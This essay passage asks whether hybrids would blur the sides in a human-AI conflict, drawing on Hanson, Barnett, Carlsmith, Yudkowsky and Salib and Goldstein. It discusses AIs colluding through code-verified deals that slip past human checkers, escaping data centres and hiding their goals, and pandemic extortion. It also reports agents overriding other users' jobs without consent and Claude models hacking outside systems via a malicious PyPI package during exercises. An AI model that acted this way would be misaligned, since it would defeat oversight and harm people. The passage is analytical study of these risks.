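# Uploads, augmented humans and human-AI teams: would a clear line between humans and AIs remain?

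## Three kinds of hybrid and the line they might blur

Writers on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence often describe a future conflict between humanity and misaligned AIs, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers and users do not want. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith condenses this picture into the "second species" argument: AIs with general abilities would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, which is frightening. Carlsmith admits that the logic is loose and values the argument mainly as an aid to intuition.

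Misaligned AIs would probably want different things from one another. The usual explanation for why they would still act together is that they could bargain. Advanced AIs could negotiate with each other much faster than with people, might be able to inspect one another's code to see whether a promise would hold, and would all gain by dividing up resources that humans now control. People would be left out of the deal because they could neither follow the negotiations nor check the promises.

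All this assumes that everyone can tell humans from AIs, but some possible beings and organizations fit neither description well. A person's mind might run on a computer. A living person might have a brain device that does part of their thinking. A firm might consist of a few people and a great many AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) working as a unit. "Hybrid" here refers to all of these.

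### Uploads

An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain that reproduces its internal causal workings as well as its outward behaviour. The economist Robin Hanson, who has modelled an economy run by uploads, calls such a mind an "em".

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, uses the condition about internal workings to separate an emulation from a simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original when it gets the same inputs from the same starting point, but it can produce them in any way. An emulation produces them through the same causal process as the original, down to some chosen level of biological detail.

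Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the diarist would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the state of the writer's brain.

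This matters for loyalty. If the diary is full of affection for the writer's family and country, a model trained on it would express the same affection on any ordinary day. But a struggle between humans and AIs over who controls the world would be nothing like an ordinary day, and the diary gives no good reason to expect the model to keep acting like its author then. An emulation, by contrast, ought to do what the person would have done, for the person's own reasons.

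An upload can be a poor emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum standard that includes a complete and accurate wiring diagram, diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear with experience, and the chemical signalling systems that adjust whole circuits at once. A model that meets this standard counts as an emulation, but it can still match the original more or less closely. A slightly inaccurate upload might have slightly different attachments, and its friends might not notice for years.

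In the route to an upload that they describe, researchers first record the activity of the living brain. After death, they preserve the tissue, cut it into extremely thin slices, image the slices and trace the connectome, which is a map of the neurons and the connections between them. Then they fit a computer model to both sets of data and connect it to a simulated or robotic body. So far, researchers have complete connectomes only for small animals such as worms and fruit flies. The slicing destroys the brain, so a person who took this route would never meet their upload. The upload would remember a human life up to the recording, but it would depend on computer hardware and electricity, as an AI does.

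A system built on the general plan of the human brain, without copying any particular person's brain, is an AI with an unusual design rather than an upload.

### Augmented humans

An augmented human is a biological person whose abilities have been increased by implants, drugs, or genetic selection or editing. Grouping these methods together as "enhancement" hides differences that matter for the question of sides.

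A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Reading devices pick up electrical activity and translate it, for instance into cursor movements for someone who is paralysed. Writing devices stimulate nerve tissue, as a cochlear implant does for hearing or a deep brain stimulator does for the tremor of Parkinson's disease. These examples restore a lost ability, and raising a healthy person's abilities is a further step. Zanichelli and colleagues draw a parallel distinction in laboratory work between recording neurons, which shows what activity goes along with a behaviour, and switching selected neurons on or off, which shows what causes it. A device that can cause activity can in principle change what its wearer does or wants. A device that only reads can reveal its wearer's secrets, but it can influence the wearer's aims only through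 what appears on the screen.

Drugs also change the brain, sometimes a lot, but they do so diffusely, and the manufacturer can't control a pill's effects once someone has swallowed it. Genetic selection acts earlier still, when parents choose among embryos, and the resulting person grows up with no device and no open channel to anybody. That person might be much cleverer than other people but would otherwise be an ordinary human being with ordinary dependencies. Someone with a writing implant, however, has a continuing relationship with whoever maintains its software. If the worry is that augmented people might drift towards the AIs, or that AIs might pull them, that relationship looks more important than the gain in ability.

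### Human-AI teams

A human-AI team is a group of people and AI systems that acts as one unit. The smallest is one worker with an AI assistant, where the person sets the task, reads the answer and can close the window. The legal scholar Junhai Liu describes companies in China that go a little further, under the names "one person + AI" and "lean team + AI". In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on the Legal Status of AI-Empowered One-Person Companies* (2026), he calls them new forms of entrepreneurship that national and local policy is speeding up.

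In a firm of three people and three thousand agents, each person would supervise a thousand agents if they split the work evenly. In an eight-hour day, each agent would then get just under half a minute of human attention. The three people can still set goals, read the summaries the agents write and shut the agents down, but they cannot know most of what their firm does.

An AI can also direct humans. At Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 as an experiment, an AI agent named Luna decides on stock and prices and hires the human staff, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. Lawmakers who want to give such businesses a legal form have so far kept a person or a company involved. A bill in Argentina for "non-human corporations" would still require a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability,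 as Stanciuc reported in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). Delaware's proposed Artificial Intelligence Company would have a single member, which could be a human or a corporation, according to Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*.

Unlike the other hybrids, a team can split up. An upload or a person with an implant has one mind and has to take one side, but a team's people can take one side and its agents another, so a serious conflict might divide a firm.

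### What a being is, what it is owed, and whose side it takes

Arguments about hybrids tend to conflate three questions. The first is what kind of thing a being is, including whether it is biological or digital, whether it is conscious, and whether it is a copy of someone. The second is what moral standing it has, that is, whether its interests count and what others owe it. The third is which side it would take in a conflict.

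The answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. A dog has moral standing but takes no side in a civil war. A person who spies for an invading army is fully human and has full moral standing, but is on the other side. Company law has long separated kind from legal status too, since a corporation can own a forest without being conscious. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue separately against two kinds of legal personhood for AI. They think present AI systems do not qualify for personhood that rests on consciousness, and they oppose "juristic" personhood for AIs, the kind corporations have, because of its consequences.

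A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives would declare all AI systems non-sentient and then, "as a result", deny them legal personhood, marriage, company office and ownership of property. But a ban on owning property does not follow from non-sentience, since corporations are not sentient and can own property. According to News From The States, Claggett, the sponsor of a similar bill in Ohio, believes that humans differ fundamentally from machines because God made them in his image. He also wants courts to be able to trace every harm to a human and not to "some machine that somebody hid behind". This is a better reason for the ban because it concerns accountability, and so would apply even if the AI were conscious.

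Whether a clear line between humans and AIs would remain is a question of the last sort, about sides. The line is the boundary along which parties would take sides in a serious conflict, and it need not match any boundary that biologists or philosophers would draw. People could agree on a test of who belongs with humanity, such as what a being is made of, whom it descends from or what it values, and still find that the actual coalitions formed along different lines. Kind and standing do influence sides, though. For example, an upload whom the courts class as software shares a grievance with AIs that it would not otherwise have had.

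### A law on land and power stations

Suppose a legislature is debating a law that would let AI-run firms own land and power stations in their own name. Current proposals come close to this. Stan describes how a Delaware AI company could hold and sell property at its agent's direction, and sue or be sued in its own name. Quinn reports that the proposal was still a draft in November 2026. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on October 26 to ask for documents. House Bill 469, as introduced in the Ohio Legislature, would instead forbid AI systems to manage a company or hold title to any property, including real estate.

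Land and electricity make a good test because all five parties in the dispute need them. People live on land and grow food on it. AIs and uploads run on hardware that occupies land and draws power.

An unaugmented pensioner who rents a flat and heats it with electricity would have to bid against much richer buyers for housing and electricity, which is a reason to oppose the law. But if the pension fund owns land that AI-run firms want to buy, the law would raise the pensioner's income.

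A worker with a brain implant competes with AI agents for jobs and might oppose the law for that reason. But the implant needs regular updates, so if its maker is an AI-run firm that wants its own power supply, the worker has a strong personal interest in the firm doing well.

The upload may have grandchildren among the proposed law's opponents, and it has reason to join them, since higher electricity prices would make it run more slowly or not at all. But it could also have reason to support the proposal. If existing law defines an AI system as any software that can reason, courts may classify the upload as one, and it then could not own the machine it runs on unless the proposal passes.

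The three-person firm can already buy a power station because it has human owners. The current rule protects it from competitors without human owners, so it has a commercial reason to lobby against the change. Its owners might still want the change if they hope to retire and leave the agents in charge.

Even the autonomous AI, which seems most certain to favor the law, might oppose it. An AI that faithfully serves a farmers' cooperative would argue the cooperative's case against the law. A misaligned AI that already controls property through a human front might quietly prefer a ban because it would hold back its rivals.

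So the pensioner, the upload and the three-person firm could campaign together against the worker and the autonomous AI, and both sides could have ordinary motives. Other coalitions are about as easy to construct.

Alliances like these are common in ordinary politics, however, and may be a poor guide to a fight for survival. Ten years on, the law might have passed and AI-run firms might own most of the power stations. If the legislature then voted to take the stations back, and the firms refused and threatened to cut the supply, the pension fund's returns would matter less than whether the heating worked. The worker and the upload would each depend on both camps. They might become a middleman minority, a term historians and sociologists use for a distinct group that holds the trading, lending or administrative roles between a ruling group and the mass of the population.

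The three main views disagree about where the five would stand at that point. On the first, no clean line would remain. Every camp would include humans, AIs and hybrids, and the camps would be divided by what their members own, where they live and whom they work for. Hanson's Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) fits this view, since it treats AIs as humanity's descendants, who should be free to choose what they become. On the second view, there would still be two sides, because the AIs' advantages in dealing with each other would draw them together once the stakes were high enough, and every hybrid would end up with them or with the humans. On the third, the pensioner would be alone. Uploads, augmented people and AI-heavy firms would find it easier to deal with AIs than with unaugmented humans, who would become the out-group, meaning people the others regard as not their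 own and treat less well for that reason.

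## The case that no clean line would remain

Robin Hanson and Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, have argued at length that AIs would join human society instead of opposing it as a rival group. Neither relies much on hybrids, although hybrids would strengthen their case.

### Hanson on "othering"

When Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock asked for the chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100, the median AI expert said 3.9%. The median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record in prediction, said 0.38%. Hanson had heard that discussion narrowed the gap between the two groups on nuclear weapons, bioterrorism and carbon dioxide, but not on AI. To find out why, he recorded conversations with people on various sides and presented his conclusions in the blog essay *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*. His best single explanation was that "some of us 'other' the AIs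 more". People differ in how partial they feel towards humans over AIs, and he thinks this feeling shapes their other opinions.

His case against that partiality begins with a prediction that companies will want early AIs that can fill jobs designed for humans and that humans find comfortable to work with. He therefore expects these AIs to share many human values, habits and ways of thinking. While AIs remain a minority of the economy, he expects their values to change along with human values. Once they dominate it, their values will keep drifting, with less human influence.

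Hanson thinks such drift is not unique to AI. Human attitudes have varied enormously between periods and places, and he expects them to change faster in future even without AI. Each generation would still become richer and more capable than the one before and push its elders out of positions of power. Our descendants might even hide their intentions and then seize their elders' property by force. Yet the people most worried about AI want far tighter control over it than they would accept for most humans and organisations.

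People already live among firms and nations that are much more capable than any individual. Hanson thinks law and competition, more than goodwill between humans, explain why these prey on people relatively little. If he is right, AIs that feel no affection for people could still have good reasons to leave them alone.

If AIs begin much like us, change as our descendants would have changed anyway and face the same incentives, then fearing them in particular looks like prejudice. Hanson suspects that evolution made humans favour particular factions, and that we generalise this into distrusting others in proportion to how different they feel. To many people, AI feels about as different as anything could. Carlsmith has written a reply to the charge of prejudice.

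Hanson's evidence for prejudice is that people who worry about AI also tend to expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive, similar to one another and good at organising a revolt, and to see human nature as more fixed. He says these correlations would be puzzling if partiality didn't explain them. But someone who expects AI training to produce a mindless optimiser would reach most of the same opinions without any tribal feeling. One reader made roughly this point in a comment on the essay, comparing the feared AIs to "grey goo", imaginary self-copying machines that nobody credits with values.

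Othering could also create the line that Hanson thinks people imagine. If most voters see AIs as a rival tribe and back laws that treat them as one, AIs with nothing else in common will share a grievance. So the more accurate Hanson's diagnosis is, the less confident he can be that humans and AIs will mix. His prediction depends mainly on his claim about law and competition, which Barnett develops further.

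### Barnett on rights and trade

In an April 2024 post in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett doubted that any individual AI would ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expected instead that "unaligned AIs will integrate into society", where they would campaign for legal rights, take jobs, and spend their earnings on whatever they wanted. Since both parties to a trade normally gain, humans might be better off with them around.

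In a later essay, *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett argues that the first AI agents with goals of their own will probably be too weak to take over. Their owners will be able to alter or delete them, so the agents will try either to copy themselves out of the data centre or to persuade humans to free them. Without legal rights, they have a strong reason to hide their goals. If they can own property, an AI that cares only about paperclips can say so openly and buy them. As long as it has roughly human abilities, theft or fraud would be a poor strategy, because it could be switched off and would then get no paperclips.

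Barnett compares these AIs to genetically engineered humans, who would eventually surpass other people in intelligence, persuasion and the ability to deceive. Few people would conclude that these humans must therefore overthrow the government. He expects both groups to work largely within existing institutions.

The comparison shows that greater ability doesn't by itself produce a revolt. It is a weaker guide to AIs, because engineered children would take twenty years to grow up, would have ordinary parents and would presumably keep most human feelings, while an AI can be copied a thousand times within hours. The example works better as a prediction about augmented humans, who could become a more capable class without fighting everyone else.

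A commenter on the second essay made a sharper objection, that an AI with property rights can obtain more paperclips than one without them, but might obtain more still if it also secretly released a pandemic, since AIs do not fall ill. Most people never seriously consider such plans because they badly want to fit into their culture, and an AI might lack that wish. Barnett had cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that wars between rational parties result from failures of bargaining and that differences in values alone are not enough to cause them. The commenter replied that the "bargain" here would be extortion, because people might well pay an AI not to release a pandemic, and the same AI could then ask for more.

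This seems to me-too strong a temptation for trade alone to remove.

Secret, profitable harm would remain possible under any set of property rights, but it would not amount to a war between humans and AIs. The commenter guesses that a global upheaval would benefit about half of all AIs and hurt the rest, and those that stood to lose would have reason to help humans catch the culprit. So the objection weakens Barnett's hope for peace more than it weakens the claim that the sides would be mixed.

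Humans might still not do well even if each side included both humans and AIs. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett describes "peaceful human disempowerment", in which humans lose much of their share of wealth, prestige and authority without violence.

### The argument from hybrids

Hybrids supply a further argument, which does not require AIs to resemble people:

1. Uploads, augmented humans and human-AI teams will fill the gap between unaugmented humans and autonomous AIs.
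2. Their family ties, jobs, maintenance contracts and property will connect them to parties on both sides of that gap.
3. In a serious conflict, parties will follow such ties even when this means opposing their own kind.
4. Serious conflicts will therefore set firms, states or owners against each other, and every camp will contain humans, AIs and hybrids.

The first premise is not enough by itself. Day and night are easy to tell apart even though dusk falls between them. If there were only a few thousand uploads and implant wearers, billions of people and billions of AIs could still easily tell each other apart. For no clean line to remain, hybrids would have to be numerous or hold positions that others could not do without.

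The second premise is plausible, since firms that combine people and agents already exist and have owners, customers and suppliers. But a tie can lead to distrust as well as trust. The worker with the implant, for example, might come to fear the firm that maintains it.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose two shipping firms are fighting over a port, each made up of ten people and ten thousand AI agents. If the first firm wins, its agents get more work and more computing power. They could do better still by agreeing with the other firm's agents to cut out all twenty people and share both businesses. They might refuse because they want what their owners want, or because they distrust the other agents. They might also fear the courts and other firms, which is the reason Hanson and Barnett give.

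The presence of hybrids doesn't guarantee any of these reasons, but it could help. The usual story about AIs uniting assumes that people can't follow their negotiations. If some of the twenty were uploads running at the agents' speed, the agents would find it harder to plot unnoticed.

### Agents that work for different people

A small version of such conflicts already exists, because people now send their own AI agents into shared workspaces. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) describes 77 simulated scenarios in which several users together wanted more of something than was available. In one setting, researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text used to measure AI usage. In the others, programmers shared a release deadline, patients shared a full clinic calendar, and groups shared a food order or a booking.

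For each scenario they compared a single coordinating agent that served everyone with a team of agents, one for each user. They tested teams with and without a way to exchange messages. They usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario and used up to five models in each setting. The table gives results for two of the models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the displaced patient. The other figures are percentages of the best achievable value.

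| Setting | One coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | Separate agents with messages (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Release deadline | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% |

In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Without messages, the token-budget teams fell to 7% and 2%.

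Some of the agents' behaviour looks like conflict between user-and-agent pairs. In the token setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, though Opus 5 agents never did. In the group orders and bookings, at least one agent overrode another user's request in between 65% and 77% of team runs, for instance by removing a dish that user had asked for.

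Most of the loss seems to have had more ordinary causes. As token-budget teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the orders and bookings, the agent about to commit had nearly always been sent the relevant request, but in a third to a half of runs it went ahead before the message arrived. Runs with uninvited interference usually scored higher than runs without it, so stopping someone else's less important job may have been sensible. In the clinic, three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' score from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's.

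Agents running on the same model often failed to act as one, even though they could talk to each other. For the question of sides, this is weak evidence against the view that AIs would strike bargains easily. It is weak because appointing a team leader or adding a few instructions fixed much of the problem, and AIs with a motive to combine could do either for themselves.

These experiments also could not have detected agents siding with each other against their users, because Paliskara and colleagues assigned each agent a user and gave the agents nothing to gain by joining forces against the users. The agents were sharing budgets and dinner orders, and nobody's control over them was at stake. The four settings make it credible that everyday disputes will be between users, which is the easy part of the third premise, but they provide almost no evidence about a struggle for control.

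### How large a gap in power trade can survive

Peace through trade and law requires each party to have something to gain or fear from the other. An AI that could do everything better than people, and could defeat them without loss to itself, might have nothing to gain or fear from them.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein try to work out where this limit lies. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs that have no legal relations. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. If both ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets zero. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000.

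A treaty against attacking would not solve the problem, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as a trade of computing time for a vaccine. In the model, each exchange gives each side 3, and the two sides can keep trading, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage.

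Their numbers are only illustrative, but the structure has two weaknesses. First, mutual attack remains an equilibrium even with trade, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in a 2024 draft of the article, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Second, a distant exchange counts as much as an immediate one in the model. The published article says that dropping this assumption would generally just mean more exchanges were needed, but that is true only if the parties are very patient. If each exchange is worth over 0.06% less to a party than the one before, even an endless series is worth less than 5,000. At one exchange a day, that means discounting the future by about 20% a year. A pension fund discounts it less steeply than that, but an AI that expects its developer to replace it within months might not.

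The draft also divides AIs by power. Humans can reliably control a low-power AI, so giving it rights changes little. A high-power AI could destroy humanity with almost no loss to itself, so rights would not restrain it. Rights make a difference in the wide range between, but they could backfire if an AI in that range used them to become so powerful that it had nothing left to fear from a war or to gain from trade.

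Salib and Goldstein use an example to show how the destruction caused by war can make peace better for both sides. Suppose a war between humans and AIs would destroy a fifth of all resources, and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each would expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave each more than 40%. If the AIs were powerful enough to have a 99% chance of winning, they would expect about 79% from war, and humans would expect less than 1%. Both sides could still prefer peace even if it left humans with only 1% of everything.

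The gains from trade last longer than one might expect, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour should pay an accountant $300 to do her taxes even if she could do them herself in half an hour, because she could earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better, because its chips have more valuable uses. But if the AI were short of energy, which people also consume, its incentive would be to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark", according to the draft.

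A shortage of chips would give AIs a reason to employ biological people, but it would also make every upload a competitor for hardware. Trade could then separate uploads from other humans even if no one were hostile to either group.

The draft suggests several ways to keep the gap in power from growing too wide. The law could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight and deny them a right to copy themselves, since an AI that can easily coordinate with many copies of itself may have less reason to cooperate with people. Humans could build an imperfect off switch, or a system that would cripple advanced chip production if AIs attacked. AIs might also pay for brain-computer interfaces that made people more useful to them, so that augmentation would help keep trade going.

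Barnett answers the power objection by arguing that AIs would check each other. Weak AIs come first, so AIs will already hold property and depend on courts by the time they far surpass people. Any AI that tried to seize everything would threaten the others' contracts as well. He adds that newer models will eventually make each AI obsolete, which gives it a reason to oppose any rule that lets the strong rob the weak.

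That is a good answer to the fear of a single AI seizing power. It is less convincing against a coalition of most AIs, which could keep respecting one another's property while no longer protecting human property. Hybrids offer the best reply to this second fear, because if most AI-run firms had human shareholders, uploaded directors and customers with implants, a decree against human owners would also hurt the AIs that did business with them. Salib and Goldstein's game cannot represent this, because it treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another, though they mention in their draft that rival human groups might align AIs to their own interests, setting those AIs against each other. How much mixed ownership would protect humans depends on how hard it is to undo, and it could be easy to undo if AIs keep the share registers, as they might well do.

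## The case that humans and AIs would still form two sides

Hanson's charge that worried people "other" the AIs would be fair if they had nothing against AIs except that they are different. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs the charge as an argument:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would make the future almost worthless.
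2. In fact, AIs are no more likely than future humans to do these things or to have such values.
3. The extra fear is therefore an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

Carlsmith replies to step 2. He imagines a man called Bob who, unlike you, is willing to murder. You would be right to fear Bob gaining power because of what he would do with it, rather than because he is different. Carlsmith grants that people have often mistaken harmless differences for murderous ones and that this history calls for caution. But he argues that "not all fear is hatred" and that tolerance does not require ignoring a threat.

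Hanson supports step 2 by predicting that companies will design AIs to fit into human jobs. Carlsmith thinks this is far from showing that AIs will have values like ours. An AI that handles complaints politely has learned what customers like to hear, which reveals little about how it would use control of a power grid. Carlsmith also doubts that laws protecting humans would keep binding AIs that held most of the means of force. He gives these doubts only a few sentences, which show a gap in Hanson's argument but don't refute it. Hanson also argues that human values would drift a long way even without AI. Carlsmith replies that this would be a reason to worry about future humans too.

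This defence makes it harder to argue that there would be two sides. If the fear is about conduct, the group to fear is whoever would kill or steal on a large scale, and that group could include some humans, such as Bob, and exclude many AIs. To predict a conflict between humans and AIs, one must also assume that most powerful AIs would be dangerous and that they would act together.

### Yudkowsky on deals that exclude humans

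Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI for more than twenty years, makes both additions without any dislike of machines. In *Cosmopolitan value* (2017), he writes that he and others who work on AI alignment would be "fine with a weird and wonderful intergalactic civilization" of non-organic beings. They object to a paperclip maximiser, an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, because it would build no such civilisation. He describes the dispute as one about what AIs would do, not about how widely people should extend their concern.

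In TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), Yudkowsky writes that the danger from AI does not depend on whether AIs are conscious. But he adds that people might create conscious digital minds without knowing it, and that such minds "ought to have rights and shouldn't be owned". The essay *AI welfare vs. AI rights* argues on different grounds that AIs with at least the agency and intelligence of human adults should have legal rights to act independently. Yudkowsky would stop large training runs altogether, so he can believe both that people should not make such a mind and that they would owe it its freedom if they did.

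Yudkowsky expects AIs to act together because they could make deals that humans cannot join. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he imagines humanity alongside 20 superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any person, which all want different things. The natural outcome, he writes, is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

One of his examples shows how this could happen without any messages. People use an AI that secretly wants paperclips to check nanotechnology designs from another AI, which secretly wants staples. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. This can work even if the designer doesn't know what the checker wants, as long as the checker can verify the commitment by reasoning about the designer's code. In a simpler version, the designer hides code in its design for a third AI that would visibly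 divide the universe between the designer and the checker.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes other ways AIs could cooperate. They might redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or jointly oversee the building of an AI that represents them all. Humans could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

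On this account, the line separates minds that can check whether the others mean to keep their promises from minds that can't. Weaker AIs would be left out along with humans. A superintelligence might read an upload's program and see that the upload meant to keep a promise, but the upload could not check the superintelligence in return.

The account also depends on an ability that no one has yet, which is to read a neural network well enough to tell which promises it will keep. *AGI Ruin* itself stresses that people have no idea what goes on inside large networks, and an AI built from one might find other networks just as hard to read. A useful test would be to have an AI examine another model's internal workings, predict which promises that model will keep, and compare its accuracy with people's. Deals that exclude humans become more likely if the AI does much better, but if people's tools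 keep pace, people could check the same promises and join the deal.

### A blurred border can still divide two camps

Humans and AIs could still form two camps even if hybrids exist, just as people can tell day from night despite dusk. Each camp would need only many members who clearly belong to it and some way of acting together.

Humans and AIs could go to war even if uploads had left philosophers unable to define "human". There was likewise no clear line between Dutch and German, because the traditional dialects of the eastern Netherlands shaded into those of north-western Germany from village to village. When Germany invaded in May 1940, the two armies still had separate uniforms, commanders and governments.

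The example also supports Hanson, because the front followed a political border and each army contained speakers of many dialects. A future war could likewise divide two states that each had human, AI and uploaded soldiers. A vague line between humans and AIs would rule out neither that war nor one between humans and AIs, so the sides would depend on who managed to organise.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay gives a reason to doubt that AIs would form a single side. Clever people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but they have varied interests and don't think of themselves as a group, and AIs may be similar. Anyone planning a violent takeover also has to tell others, any of whom might expose the plan.

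How much safety this provides depends on how alike the AIs are. Suppose a plot needs 300 AIs and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the plot stays secret only about 5% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same decision, it stays secret 99% of the time. The commenter warns against assuming the second case, and criticises a takeover story by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in which "Alex" refers to both a single copy and all the copies acting together. Another commenter replied that the reassuring argument depends on many AIs being reliably aligned. If they aren't, the AIs might not form one coalition, but the result for humans could be much the same.

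An experiment could test this by giving several AIs a chance to gain by working together to cheat all their users, along with a private way to report the scheme. Frequent reports, even from copies of the AIs that joined in, would support Hanson and Barnett. If copies nearly always kept quiet together, and AIs from rival developers did too, a split between humans and AIs would look much more likely.

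### Hybrids may be too few or too weak

Hybrids with close ties to both sides might still make little difference if there were few of them, or if AIs were far more capable. Yudkowsky's article in TIME compares humanity facing a hostile superhuman AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a very strong chess program. He asks readers to picture a civilisation that thinks millions of times faster than humans. At a million times human speed, an AI would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. An augmented human who thought ten times as fast as anyone alive today would need five weeks, and would be about as helpless as everyone else in a conflict with such an AI.

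Human-AI teams could be very common and still be weak without their AIs. If the AI agents in a three-person firm turned against its owners, they would take nearly all of the firm's abilities with them.

Hanson (2012), in *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict*, is calmer about such gaps. He was replying to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had described conflicts between minds of greater and lesser capacity. Hanson agrees that capacities will grow enormously within centuries and that these conflicts will occur, but says similar conflicts are common between generations.

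Generations rarely fight as two camps, partly because there are people of every age in between. A country with only twenty-year-olds and eighty-year-olds might divide more easily. So Hanson's comparison to generations works best if hybrids, or AIs of middling ability, fill the gap between ordinary people and the strongest AIs. Barnett expects weak AIs to come first, which would fill the gap for a while. But developers retire old models, and the gap could reopen if nobody had a reason to keep the weaker ones running.

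Barnett could also reply that a few hundred hybrids would be enough if they did something vital that nobody else could do, such as running an electricity grid. A grid operator could test whether it needs the people in its human-AI teams by sending them home for a month. If blackouts began, AIs would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with those people. If the grid ran almost as well without them, the teams would offer little protection, however many there were.

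### When both camps demand a choice

Even numerous and powerful hybrids might not hold the two sides together, because a conflict can make it too expensive to deal with both.

Suppose an upload earns 10 from trading with humans and 10 from trading with AIs, for a total of 20 in peacetime. Once a conflict starts, each camp worries that any goods or information it gives the upload will reach the enemy, so each penalizes the upload for dealing with the other. If each penalty is 4, the upload earns 12 by trading with both camps and only 10 by choosing one, so it keeps trading with both. If each penalty is 6, trading with both earns only 8, and the upload does better to choose one. When both camps impose penalties, each penalty only has to be slightly more than half the value of trading with one camp to make choosing a side worthwhile.

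As other hybrids side with either humans or AIs, those that remain in between can charge more for their services. This gives them a reason not to choose a side, which slows the split into two groups, but it may also make them look like profiteers.

Penalties could be far higher in practice, since a camp might cut off an upload's electricity or an implant's updates. Hybrids would therefore tend to join whichever camp controlled what they needed to survive, even if their friends and family were in the other camp.

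Some people already want laws that could divide humans from AIs. In 2026, Space War reported that a broad coalition had called for a ban on legal personhood for AI systems. If courts classed uploads as software, such a ban would push them towards the AI side. At the time of the report, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from technology, was running "Protect What's Human", an $8 million advertising campaign aimed at voters in five US states. In *Keep the Coalition Large* on If Anyone Builds It, however, Yudkowsky and Soares decline to campaign against AI in general, because they want support for a ban on superintelligence from people who disagree about AI art and drone warfare.

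The argument from forced choice assumes that the camps already exist. If two alliances of states went to war, the same penalties would make uploads choose an alliance, but each alliance would still contain humans, AIs and hybrids. Forced choice sharpens an existing division, but it doesn't explain why humans would be on one side and AIs on the other.

Law could explain why humans and AIs would still form two sides, but law can change. Salib and Goldstein argue that existing law makes violent conflict between humans and AIs more likely. If they are right that giving AIs contract and property rights would reduce that risk, the same rights would also make it easier for hybrids to keep dealing with both humans and AIs.

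A serious trade war would offer an early sign of whether humans and AIs would form two opposing sides or mixed camps. If firms that rely heavily on AI backed their own governments, Hanson and Barnett's picture of mixed camps would be more plausible. The case for two sides would be stronger if AI agents in rival countries began helping one another against the governments and owners they worked for.

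### Reckless models without allies

Some AI models have already attacked real companies, which might look like the start of a conflict between humans and AIs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security exercises. The task in each exercise was to find a secret piece of information on a target machine. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

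Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, uploading a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When researchers re-ran it from points in the recorded run and added stronger signs that the internet was real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

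Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as covered by the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

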